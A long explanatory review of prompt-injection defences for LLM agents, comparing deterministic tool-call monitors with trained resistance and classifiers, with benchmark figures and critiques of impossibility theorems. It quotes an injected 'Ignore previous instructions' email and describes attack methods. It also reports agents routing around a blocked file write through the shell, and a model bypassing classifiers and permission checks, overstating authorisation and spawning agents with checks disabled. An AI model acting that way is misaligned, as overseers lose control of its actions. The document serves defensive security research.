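# Deterministic controllers and learned models as carriers of security guarantees in LLM agents

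## What it means for one part of an agent to carry a guarantee

An LLM agent is ordinary software that runs a large language model in a loop. The model requests an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the software performs it. The model then receives the result and chooses the next action. An agent reads text from many sources and acts with its user's authority, so a mistake or a planted instruction can cause an unwanted payment, a data leak or a deletion. A guarantee is a statement about what the system will not do that holds for every input the stated assumptions allow. Security researchers study which part of an agent can carry such a guarantee. The candidates are the trained model and the ordinary code that checks each action before it runs.

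*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One email, from a stranger, contains the words "Ignore previous instructions" and an order to send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The stranger does not have to break into anything, because the assistant already has tools for reading and sending mail, both of which the user's task requires.

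### The agent loop

The application first sends the model a single text containing the developer's standing instructions (the system message), the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model then generates text that is either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a function for the application to run and gives its arguments. The application parses the tool call, runs the function, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies to the user.

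In the email case, the first tool call fetches the messages. Their text, including the stranger's, joins the user's request in the conversation, and the model processes all of it together. On the next pass, the model may write the summary and request an email to the manager, or it may request an email to the stranger. The attack can fail because the model does not request the email to the stranger. It can also fail one step later, because a tool call is only text until the application acts on it. Costa and colleagues point out that the application is responsible for running or refusing the call. Code in the application can compare the recipient with a list and drop the call.

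Protection at the model's choice is a learned defence, which relies on the trained behaviour of either the agent's own model or a second model that screens text or actions. Protection at the tool call can be a deterministic controller, which is non-learned code that allows, blocks or changes each action according to fixed rules, called its policy. The model has to process a conversation that the attacker partly wrote and that may run to thousands of words, while the controller can work from a function name and a few fields.

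### Prompt injection and the threat model

The stranger's email is an example of indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an agent reads so that it acts against its user's wishes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, classifies an injection as direct if a user types the malicious content and indirect if the agent retrieves it in a web page, document or tool result.

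*On Task, Off Track* (2026) formalises this idea. The system's input is a pair x = (t, u), where t contains the trusted instructions and u contains third-party content. Content in u may inform the work and even offer guidance on how to do it, but no instruction in u can by itself authorise a departure from t. The attacker writes an instruction δ and inserts it at a chosen location in u, leaving the original content in place. C(u) is the set of all variants of u that such insertions can produce. A guarantee has to hold for every member of C(u), whatever the wording or language of δ, while testing covers only a few members.

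Operating systems have long separated instructions from data, but a language model receives both through one channel. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating them inside the model's context as an open research problem, including how to define the separation precisely and whether anyone could build a practical model that provably respects it. Even with such a model, the paper argues, hostile data could still reach the arguments of a tool call. For example, a forged invoice can supply the wrong account number without containing any instruction.

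Any guarantee also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, sort attackers by their access. External attackers can only alter material that the agent may later retrieve, user-level attackers can write into the agent's input, and internal attackers can reach components such as the model or its memory. Costa and colleagues assume an external attacker who can tamper with data from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls, but cannot see the traffic between application and model. They trust the user's messages, the model, the system message and the tool descriptions. Kim and colleagues, however, list malicious tool descriptions as a type of attack, and a guarantee that assumes honest descriptions no longer holds if an attacker writes one.

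### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The idea of giving the check to a small, separate mechanism dates from the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it worried that one of them would write a program to take over the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written on behalf of an expert panel, set out what a defence would need. The central part of that defence is the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do.

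The system must always invoke such a mechanism, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) credits the underlying ideas to Lampson, Graham and Denning, and others, and takes "small enough" to mean that someone can prove the mechanism correct. GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system, was too large to meet this requirement, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. A large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can work out from them what it will do with every possible email.

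*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same requirements to current agent defences. Rules in the system prompt met none of the requirements, because the model might not follow the rules, injected text in the same input can override them, and nobody can verify their effect. Training a model to separate instructions from data partly met the requirement of being hard to bypass and met no others. The paper rated hooks that intercept tool calls, and sandboxes around the whole agent, as both non-bypassable and tamper-proof.

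Those marks are based on argument, and the experiments in the same paper show how much can go wrong in practice. Li and colleagues tested three command-line coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's file tool had a check outside the model that blocked writes beyond the user's workspace, but the check did not cover shell commands, which could write to the same location. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

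A guarantee's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. These parts are "trusted" in the sense that the guarantee depends on them, and a failure in any one could break it. If the email assistant's safety depends on the model ignoring the stranger, the model is in the base. If it depends on a recipient check, the base contains the check, the list of recipients, the email tool, the machine that runs them and whatever blocks other ways of sending data.

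*Kairos* (2026) draws this line for a complete agent system. Its trusted computing base consists of a monitor, the host machine and the layer that isolates the agent, and excludes the agent and its model. The design guarantees that every effect leaving the isolated environment passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that an effect the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside. These guarantees would hold even if the monitor approved everything, so they do not show that its policy is good. *Kairos* also assumes that the model provider does not collude with the attacker, since the system treats the channel to that provider as internal.

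### Three kinds of assurance

Claims that a defence is "secure" can refer to findings of very different strength. The weakest is a low failure rate in tests. Researchers run a set of attacks and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Sample size is one limit on this figure. Li and colleagues note that five results out of five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 0.57, so they report only that no exception occurred in five runs. By the same formula, a defence that withstood 629 attacks out of 629 could still have a true failure rate of about 0.6%. At that rate, an attacker who sent a hundred emails would have a 45% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

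The larger problem is that attackers do not draw their attacks at random from a test set. Anderson made this point about "tiger teams", groups that tested computer systems by trying to break into them. Although a successful break-in shows a flaw, a team's failure to break in shows nothing about whether the system is secure, because the outcome depends so heavily on who was on the team.

A proved bound on a probability is stronger than a test report. It is a theorem of the form "under conditions A, the chance of a violation is at most ε". The statistics behind it may resemble those of a test report, but the theorem has an explicit condition, commonly that future cases follow the same distribution as the recorded ones. An adversary who studies the defence and invents a new kind of email breaks that condition. Even when the condition holds, ε is seldom zero. If ε is one in a thousand per action,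 an agent that takes a million actions may commit a thousand violations on average without contradicting the theorem.

A proof that an action cannot occur involves no probability. Suppose a policy allows outgoing email only to addresses in a set R, which contains only the manager's address, and every outgoing message has to pass this check. Then no message can leave for an address outside R, whatever the stranger writes and whatever the model outputs. This holds regardless of how the model was trained, even if it has been hijacked. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) develops machine-checked proofs of this type, which cover every behaviour of a worst-case model. In one of its examples, a monitor tracks the tools an agent may use and removes a fixed set of them as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, so nothing in that text can cause a call to those tools.

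The proof about R does not rule out every attack. The stranger can still induce the model to write a false summary or to paste private mail into the message to the manager. The stranger can also influence R itself if the model looks up the manager's address in a mailbox that strangers can write to. Moreover, a proof about a design may not hold for the product built from it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) mentions an earlier design that came with a formal model and a proof of non-compromise, but whose practical version still let untrusted data influence the agent's plans.

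### What "deterministic" means

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* divides defences into probabilistic and deterministic. It counts training, injection detectors and special markers around untrusted text as probabilistic, because they are heuristics that cannot give deterministic guarantees. The deterministic defences are all designed to keep untrusted data out of the agent's decisions.

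A deterministic rule can still be wrong. A rule with the wrong address in R will let the wrong email out every time. Gemini CLI's file tool followed a fixed rule when it refused, but going through the shell bypassed that refusal just as reliably.

Repeatable output does not make a model any safer either. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. At zero, the model takes the most likely continuation at each step, so its output may well repeat from run to run. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models at that setting, and Costa and colleagues treat the model as a deterministic function in their proof. But a function that forwards private mail whenever its input contains a certain sentence will do so on every run, so an attacker who finds the sentence once can use it again.

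A fixed rule can carry a guarantee because people can check it over all its inputs. The recipient rule has two cases: the address is in R or it is not. The stranger's prose is not part of the comparison, so no wording can change the result for a given address. The Frontier Model Forum gives the same reason for placing limits on tools and actions outside the agent's reasoning loop, where manipulation of the context cannot override them. More complex rules keep this property as long as they stay fixed. For instance, information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before an action, and a shield lists the permitted actions for each state.

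A second model acting as a guard is a different case, even though it sits outside the agent. Li and colleagues examined the model-based permission monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both received the text of the action under review, and Codex CLI's also received tool output and the agent's own justification, so text that the agent controls reached the monitors. The monitors failed safely when the researchers fed them malformed replies, errors and dropped connections, with the action staying blocked in all ten combinations. The researchers did not test the more worrying failure, in which crafted text wins approval for a harmful action.

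### The AgentDojo benchmark

Much of the measured evidence on agent defences comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates an office workspace with email and calendar, a Slack messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and injection tasks, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting, so the workspace's 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks yield 240 cases, and all four settings yield 629. The attack text appears where an outsider could plausibly put it, in an email body or on a web page.

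Ordinary code scores each run by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account afterward to determine whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. They report the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack (its task completion rate), the share of cases in which it completes the user's task under attack without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate. However, Costa and colleagues found cases that the code wrongly counted as successful attacks even though a policy had blocked the tool call.

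In the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, the models of 2024 completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in under 25% of cases, and a separate injection detector lowered the rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because a weak model that follows an injected instruction often fails to complete the attacker's task too. Debenedetti and colleagues warned against treating their attacks as a fixed test set, since it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. They designed the benchmark so that others could add attacks aimed at each new defence.

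The benchmark has since grown. Costa and colleagues count 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings. Two defences with a reported attack success rate of zero may therefore have been tested on different sets of attacks.

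## The model as its own guard: what trained resistance achieves

When Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo in 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Developers have since trained their models to resist prompt injection, and among the strongest models the pattern has reversed. In tests of browser agents that Anthropic summarized in *Prompt Injection Robustness* (April 2026), 80.41% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, compared with 0.68% (one in 148) on the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Both models were tested without safeguards around them, so the improvement presumably comes from the model itself.

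### How a model learns to rank its sources

Special markers in the model's input show where the system message, the user's request and each tool result begin. Without further training, a model hardly favours an order in the system message over one in a tool result. Instruction-hierarchy training, which OpenAI researchers described in 2024, gives these parts different authority. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's request and then text from tools, which the model should treat only as information.

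To teach this ranking, developers write training examples in which the levels conflict. For instance, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to write a poem instead. The correct answer is the summary the model would have written without that instruction, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more likely. Developers can also let an automated attacker plant instructions while the model works, and reward the runs in which the model ignores the planted instructions and finishes the user's task. In other examples, the lower-ranking instructions are compatible with the higher ones, such as when a user asks a customer-service assistant to answer in Spanish. Without these examples, the model might learn to ignore users altogether.

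The ranking is hard to apply when the user delegates authority. A user may ask an agent to "do what Anna asks in her email", and the agent then has to follow instructions in a tool result. If Anna's email quotes a stranger's message with further orders, the agent should still refuse those orders. No marker in the text separates the two cases, so the model has to work out what the user meant.

Training produces a tendency spread over billions of parameters. No variable inside the model stores how much authority the model gives a sentence, so ordinary code cannot read or enforce that ranking. Trained resistance also depends on the integrity of the training process. Kim and colleagues' list of attacks includes model poisoning, in which someone plants a backdoor that later input can activate.

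### Classifiers that screen text and actions

A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, here "attack" and "harmless". Developers can use one to screen tool results before the agent's model reads them, and another to screen the tool calls that the model proposes. The classifier outputs a score, and ordinary code blocks anything above a threshold. This is still a learned defence because the score is learned, even though the threshold is a fixed rule. Its practical advantage is that developers can retrain the classifier in response to a new attack without changing the main model.

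Safeguards of this general type have a large measured effect. In the browser tests from April, Anthropic's safeguards cut the attack success rate from 80.41% to 7.43% against Opus 4.6, and from 55.41% to 4.05% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose one tool result in 10,000 contains an injection, and a classifier catches 99% of injections while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless results. Out of a million results, it catches 99 of the 100 injections but also flags about 10,000 harmless results, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If every alarm stops the task, false alarms interrupt far more work than real ones. Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but lets more injections through.

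A system can also respond to an alarm by switching models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer in place of Fable 5.1 when a classifier blocks a request. Anthropic left this fallback on during its injection tests because users will encounter it. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) found that every successful attack in those tests ran on the fallback model, which is less resistant than Fable 5.1.

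paddo also noted a cost in ordinary work. Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, to cybersecurity safeguards that reacted to tasks with no cybersecurity in them. Those safeguards exist to stop misuse by users, but an injection classifier can make the same kind of mistake.

### What developers measured in 2026

OpenAI published its tests of GPT-6 Sol in a system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often (2.87% against 0.01%). For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported success rates of 0.05% for direct attacks, generated by an automated attacker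 called GPT-Red, and 3.77% on average for indirect ones. If OpenAI kept the tests the same, training removed four fifths of the direct failures between the two models but only about a quarter of the indirect failures, the kind that an agent reading strangers' email mainly faces.

Anthropic's cards divide the results by "surface", the kind of environment in which the agent works. For coding, the company used an adaptive attacker from the security firm Gray Swan that revises its attempts in response to the model. According to VentureBeat, this attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) cites a rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 from the June card, based on a test with 200 attempts per scenario. It compares this with the 2.09% for Opus 4.8, which suggests that both figures include safeguards.

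Gray Swan runs a separate benchmark of indirect injection that covers several developers' models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases and against the later Claude Opus 5 in 2.0%, according to The Decoder. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1, from September, as its most robust model on this benchmark, which would put it below 2.0% if the test has not changed. Progress has been less regular on coding and computer-use safety, where Anthropic's June card placed Claude Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview.

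In the best single result, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. At 95% confidence, this is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 3%, although The Decoder suggested in its headline that the model may have solved browser-based injection.

The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 comes from PromptArmor, a security vendor with a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark places attacks inside long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark in which any attack on Gemini 4 Carbon has succeeded. If that is right, the model resists attacks very well on existing tests, but new tasks were enough to expose failures.

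These rates are not comparable across developers, because each company chose its own attacks, tasks and number of attempts. They vary widely even for one model. VentureBeat reported that, in the February 2026 system card, all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface. The figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, and in the same month Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for Anthropic's next model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

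Published learned defences have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt to them. In the largest public test of the models themselves, every model also failed at least some of the time. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a group from Gray Swan, three AI developers and the US and British government institutes for AI testing, analysed a competition in which people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least.

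### A small rate over many attempts

An attacker who can send one email can usually send many. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate per attempt, the attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and about an 87% chance in 200. To keep the risk from 200 attempts below 1%, a defence would have to fail on no more than about one attempt in 20,000.

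The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but some published results contradict this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface at 1 and 200 attempts. In both cases, repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula predicts.

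| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 2% in half of all scenarios, and no attempt succeeds in the other half. The average rate is still 1%, but after 200 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 49% of scenarios, because repeated attempts don't help in the resistant half. Sending the same text again may also add little, since a model with low randomness tends to repeat its response.

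An attacker who learns from each failure has a rising chance of success. If that chance climbs steadily from 1% to 3% over 200 attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 98%, compared with 87% if it stays at 1%. Many users also run the same model, so a text that works on one person's assistant may work on thousands of others, and many failures then happen at once. A company that multiplies an average rate by its number of users may get the expected number of incidents right and still badly underestimate the number on the worst day.

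Safeguards lowered the chance of a successful attack on Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. This helps a defender who can also detect and block an attacker after a few failures. But if an agent processes anonymous web pages all day and nobody counts the attempts, an attacker who makes 200 is still more likely than not to succeed. The Decoder noted that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and researchers at Los Alamos argue that training can never guarantee security.

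### Judgements that fixed rules cannot make

Attack rates are only part of the case for learned defenses. A rule that checks the recipient's address will still let a false summary through to the manager. Catching the falsehood requires comparing the summary with the original emails and understanding both. A model can often do this, but nobody has written a fixed rule that can do it for ordinary prose.

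The same holds for unusual requests. Someone who is moving house might ask an agent to send a copy of their passport to a letting agency. A rule against sending identity documents would block this legitimate task, while a rule allowing it would also let the agent send the passport to a fraudster posing as the agency. The two cases differ in the user's purpose and the history of the correspondence, which a model can take into account.

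Anthropic's September card contains some evidence of such judgement, though it concerns harmful requests from users rather than injections. In one test, Anthropic gave the coding agent 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 acceptable ones, such as scanning a network or testing a website for vulnerabilities. It ran each request ten times. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and successfully helped with 98.4% of the acceptable ones. The two groups can involve many of the same commands, so a list of forbidden commands would separate them poorly.

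In another test, a user asked for a scene in a novel that involved a deceptive phone call about polling locations. The model wrote about the scene but left out the script of the call, on the ground that it would work equally well outside the story. It did less well with a user who repeatedly rephrased a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept refusing, but its refusals described how to construct such a list.

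A model's judgement can also fail without an attacker. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more ready than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. Monitoring of the company's internal use caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started further agents with permission checks turned off. Together these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task. OpenAI now tests for related behaviour, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions and on respecting automated review. A model that is good at recognising deceptive emails may still be a poor guard of its own permissions, because its training also rewards it for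 completing tasks.

### The argument for probabilistic assurance in layers

If part of an agent's safety depends on judgement, assurance for the whole agent may have to be probabilistic. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) defend this position in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They consider only checks outside the model, some of which may use learned components, and leave out defences trained into the model. Their main claim is that no single layer of checks can be enough, because the facts needed for different checks become available at different times.

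In their example, a language model directs a care robot. A caregiver tells the robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. Before the robot moves, a first layer can check the plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules. A second layer can establish that one room is closed for a clinical procedure, but only after the robot has sensed its surroundings. A third layer works while the robot is moving and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

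Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract, which states the probability that the layer delivers its guarantee if its assumption holds. The first layer's guarantee supplies the second layer's assumption, and the second's supplies the third's. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the whole system is safe with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, whether or not the layers fail independently. For example, if each guarantee holds 99% of the time, the system is safe at least 97% of the time.

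The total is lower than any single layer's figure because the three layers check different things and all of them have to succeed. By contrast, a trained model and an injection classifier can both stop the same attack. If each misses 1% of attacks independently, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both, but if they always miss the same attacks, the second adds no protection. Multiplying the failure rates of three 99% layers to get one in a million is therefore wrong when every layer has to succeed.

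Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which adds to the first bound the probability of each pair of layers failing together. This tighter bound is wrong as printed. If each of the three layers fails in 1% of runs, and all three always fail in the same runs, the formula gives 97% + 3% = 100%, although the system is safe in only 99% of runs, because the formula counts the overlap once too often. Adding only the two largest of the three pairwise terms would give the correct 99%. The error does not affect the first bound or the argument about timing.

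Estimating the probabilities is a harder problem. Showing that a layer fails less than once in 1,000 runs, at 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's steps depend on one another, so standard formulas do not apply directly, and that developers must estimate the probabilities again whenever the model changes. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a developer who adopted each version would have needed three sets of estimates. An attacker can also choose inputs that were rare in the recorded runs. The paper is mainly about safety and treats security only briefly, so its probabilities describe ordinary operation better than operation under attack.

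Bensalem and colleagues claim that three layers are necessary, but they allow that one component could perform all three checks at the right moments, which they count as a hidden three-layer structure. Their argument therefore establishes when the checks must happen, but not how many separate programs should perform them. It also fits robots better than office agents, since sending an email involves no physical movement for the third layer to control.

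They accept that a yes-or-no proof is preferable to a probabilistic guarantee where someone can achieve it, but hold that this is impossible for the system as a whole, partly because a language model's output varies from run to run. That variation does not matter for some properties, such as where mail can go under a recipient check. The argument is much stronger for the first layer, which checks whether a plan matches what the caregiver meant. Nobody has formally defined that match for open-ended requests, and the available evidence consists of measured error rates.

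## The Los Alamos argument for boundaries outside the model

Bensalem and colleagues accept a probability of failure because much of what an agent should do has no formal definition. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, do not accept one for a narrower property that can be formally defined, namely whether the agent performs an action that its policy forbids. Their position paper, dated February 2026, is about agents that help scientists review literature and analyse data. Both work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre.

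The paper makes three claims. The first is that training alone cannot guarantee that a model separates commands from data when an attacker chooses the data. The second is that preventing forbidden actions therefore requires deterministic enforcement built into the system's architecture. The third is that Trinity, the design the paper proposes, is enough to guarantee that the tools it controls never execute a denied action and that the channels it labels never carry a prohibited flow of information.

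### The forgeability theorem

Bhattarai and Vu first define what a system needs in order to separate commands from data. It must have a function that classifies every input as one or the other and meets three conditions. First, the classification must come from an authenticated channel or a fixed property of the representation, never from interpreting the text. Second, the system must be able to check the classification before executing anything, and attackers must not be able to change it. Third, no input classified as data may trigger an operation reserved for commands. Processors already work this way when they look up whether a region of memory is executable instead of inferring it from the contents.

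The theorem concerns systems that send trusted instructions and untrusted content to the model in one stream of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. According to the theorem, any learned classifier is forgeable if only the content and the model's own computation determine what counts as a command. This means that an attacker could write some text that the model would treat as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability". The same applies to a guard model that reads the same stream. In the proof, which is only a sketch, the attacker can imitate a system message or search for a string that crosses the learned boundary, because the classifier judges content and the attacker controls content.

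As stated, the theorem is false, because a classifier that labels everything as data never accepts an attacker's string as a command. The theorem also needs the premise that the classifier accepts genuine commands. With that premise, the proof for isolated strings is short. If a classifier's only input is the string and it accepts that string from the developer, it must also accept an exact copy from an attacker. In a real conversation, however, the model's input also includes the string's position, and the application controls the order of the parts and the markers between them. Bhattarai and Vu reply that markers are tokens too and that an attacker can imitate them, but an application can strip reserved markers from incoming text.

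The theorem's conclusion is also weak. A model that samples its words gives every possible output some probability above zero, so it could request a forbidden action even with no attacker present. "Non-zero" covers one success in two attempts as well as one in a trillion, and the theorem doesn't establish how much work it takes to find a successful string. A random guess at a 128-bit cryptographic key also has a non-zero chance of success, but engineers rely on such keys because they can calculate that chance, about one in 3 × 10³⁸. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for a trained model when an attacker is searching for its weaknesses, and this is a better reason for the paper's advice than the theorem. The paper does limit its claim, accepting that learned defences can help and that not every deployment will be compromised.

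The necessity claim is largely true by definition. If security means no violation for any input, a defence that fails occasionally does not provide it. The paper sets the standard this high because one successful attack can leak credentials, so even a 5% attack success rate is too high. That argument is convincing for agents with access to credentials, but much less so for an agent that can do nothing worse than misfile a note.

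Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, attempt a fuller proof. Their security property requires that rewording untrusted text without changing its meaning never changes a decision such as whether to authorise a tool call. They first derive the lowest possible error rate for telling trusted from untrusted text using the model's internal representations. With equal numbers of each kind of text, this rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations (0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap). At a distance of 0.98, the error is 1%. Some overlap is certain at the input, where both kinds of text use the same words, but they have to assume it deeper in the model.

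The next step in the proof is that training covers only finitely many of an unlimited number of wordings, so correct behaviour in training cannot certify correct behaviour on a new wording. Pant and colleagues go on to conclude that the model fails on some new wording. This does not follow, because a model could behave correctly on every new wording without anyone having proved it. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) also proves a limited result, about filters that rewrite prompts. If such a filter is continuous and leaves safe prompts unchanged, it must also leave at least one borderline prompt unchanged. The result does not apply to a rule that either passes or blocks a prompt, because such a rule is not continuous.

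### Models with a separate channel for origin

The theorem assumes that nothing unforgeable in the model's input records where text came from. Role tags weaken this assumption if the application inserts them and attackers cannot. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that style affects which role a model assigns to text more than tags do. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to each token. They used the same training text for every role and changed only the tags. They then tagged user-style text as tool output. In four open models, the probes still gave it an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text.

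This misperception also predicted successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% in the group whose injected commands the probe scored as least like user text, and 70% in the group it scored as most like user text.

Other researchers have changed the model itself so that it receives each token with an origin label that no text can imitate. In *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), the application decides which tokens are data, and the model rotates the vectors that represent them by 90 degrees. Without any training against attacks, this lowered the average attack success rate across several models from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) supplies the label again at every layer. Attacks optimised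 against the model succeeded 1.6 to 9.2 times less often than with the next best method, but Kariyappa and Suh state that they offer no formal guarantee.

A more direct approach is to control the model's attention, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a factor between 0 and 1 for each attention unit to scale down the influence of untrusted tokens. They also trained a model to write injections. Its strongest version succeeded in 97% of cases against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against the same model with conventional training against injections, and 10% against the model with the new factors. Attackers with full access to the model's weights still reached a 50% success rate, using about three times as much computation.

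The effect on ordinary work varied. With the new factors, the larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, completed slightly more AgentDojo tasks, but its completion rate on another agent benchmark fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. ASIDE did much worse in the same study, completing only 10% of AgentDojo tasks, and the researchers could not get it to call tools reliably.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, apply a strong learned penalty to attention toward anything labelled untrusted. Ordinary attacks almost never succeeded, and attacks optimised with full access to the model succeeded in about 1.5% of cases. But the penalty suppresses useful content along with attacks, so an email assistant built this way might be unable to summarise a stranger's email. The training examples avoid this problem by labelling only the injected sentence as untrusted and the text around it as permitted. A real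 application cannot label text this way without first identifying which sentence is the attack.

Attention control could provide a guarantee if untrusted text had zero influence on the model, but then the model could not use the text. If the text has any influence, the model can read it, and only training determines what the text makes the model do. A separate channel therefore removes a premise of the theorem but does not meet the definition's last condition, that data must never trigger a command. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an example of the separation their theorem implies is needed, yet some attacks on ASIDE succeed.

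Shilov and colleagues make a related point about their method, which does not decide which sources are trustworthy or what the user has authorised. The surrounding software has to assign the labels, and it can get them wrong. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks in which that software gives outside content a higher level of authority, so the code that assigns labels belongs in the trusted computing base.

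### The comparison with SQL injection

Bhattarai and Vu support their case with the history of SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website builds its queries by pasting a visitor's text into a command, a visitor can type SQL into the name field and make the database run it. Filters for suspicious words reduced these attacks but did not end them. The solution was the parameterised query, in which the program sends a command with a placeholder and supplies the value separately. The database determines what the command does before it handles the value, so no value can become a command.

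David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls this comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. David C argues that a database processes commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Because the model has no internal distinction between commands and values, there is nothing for a parameterised query to enforce, and prompt injection may never have an equivalent cure. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing its access. Developers can usually repair such a program, but with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

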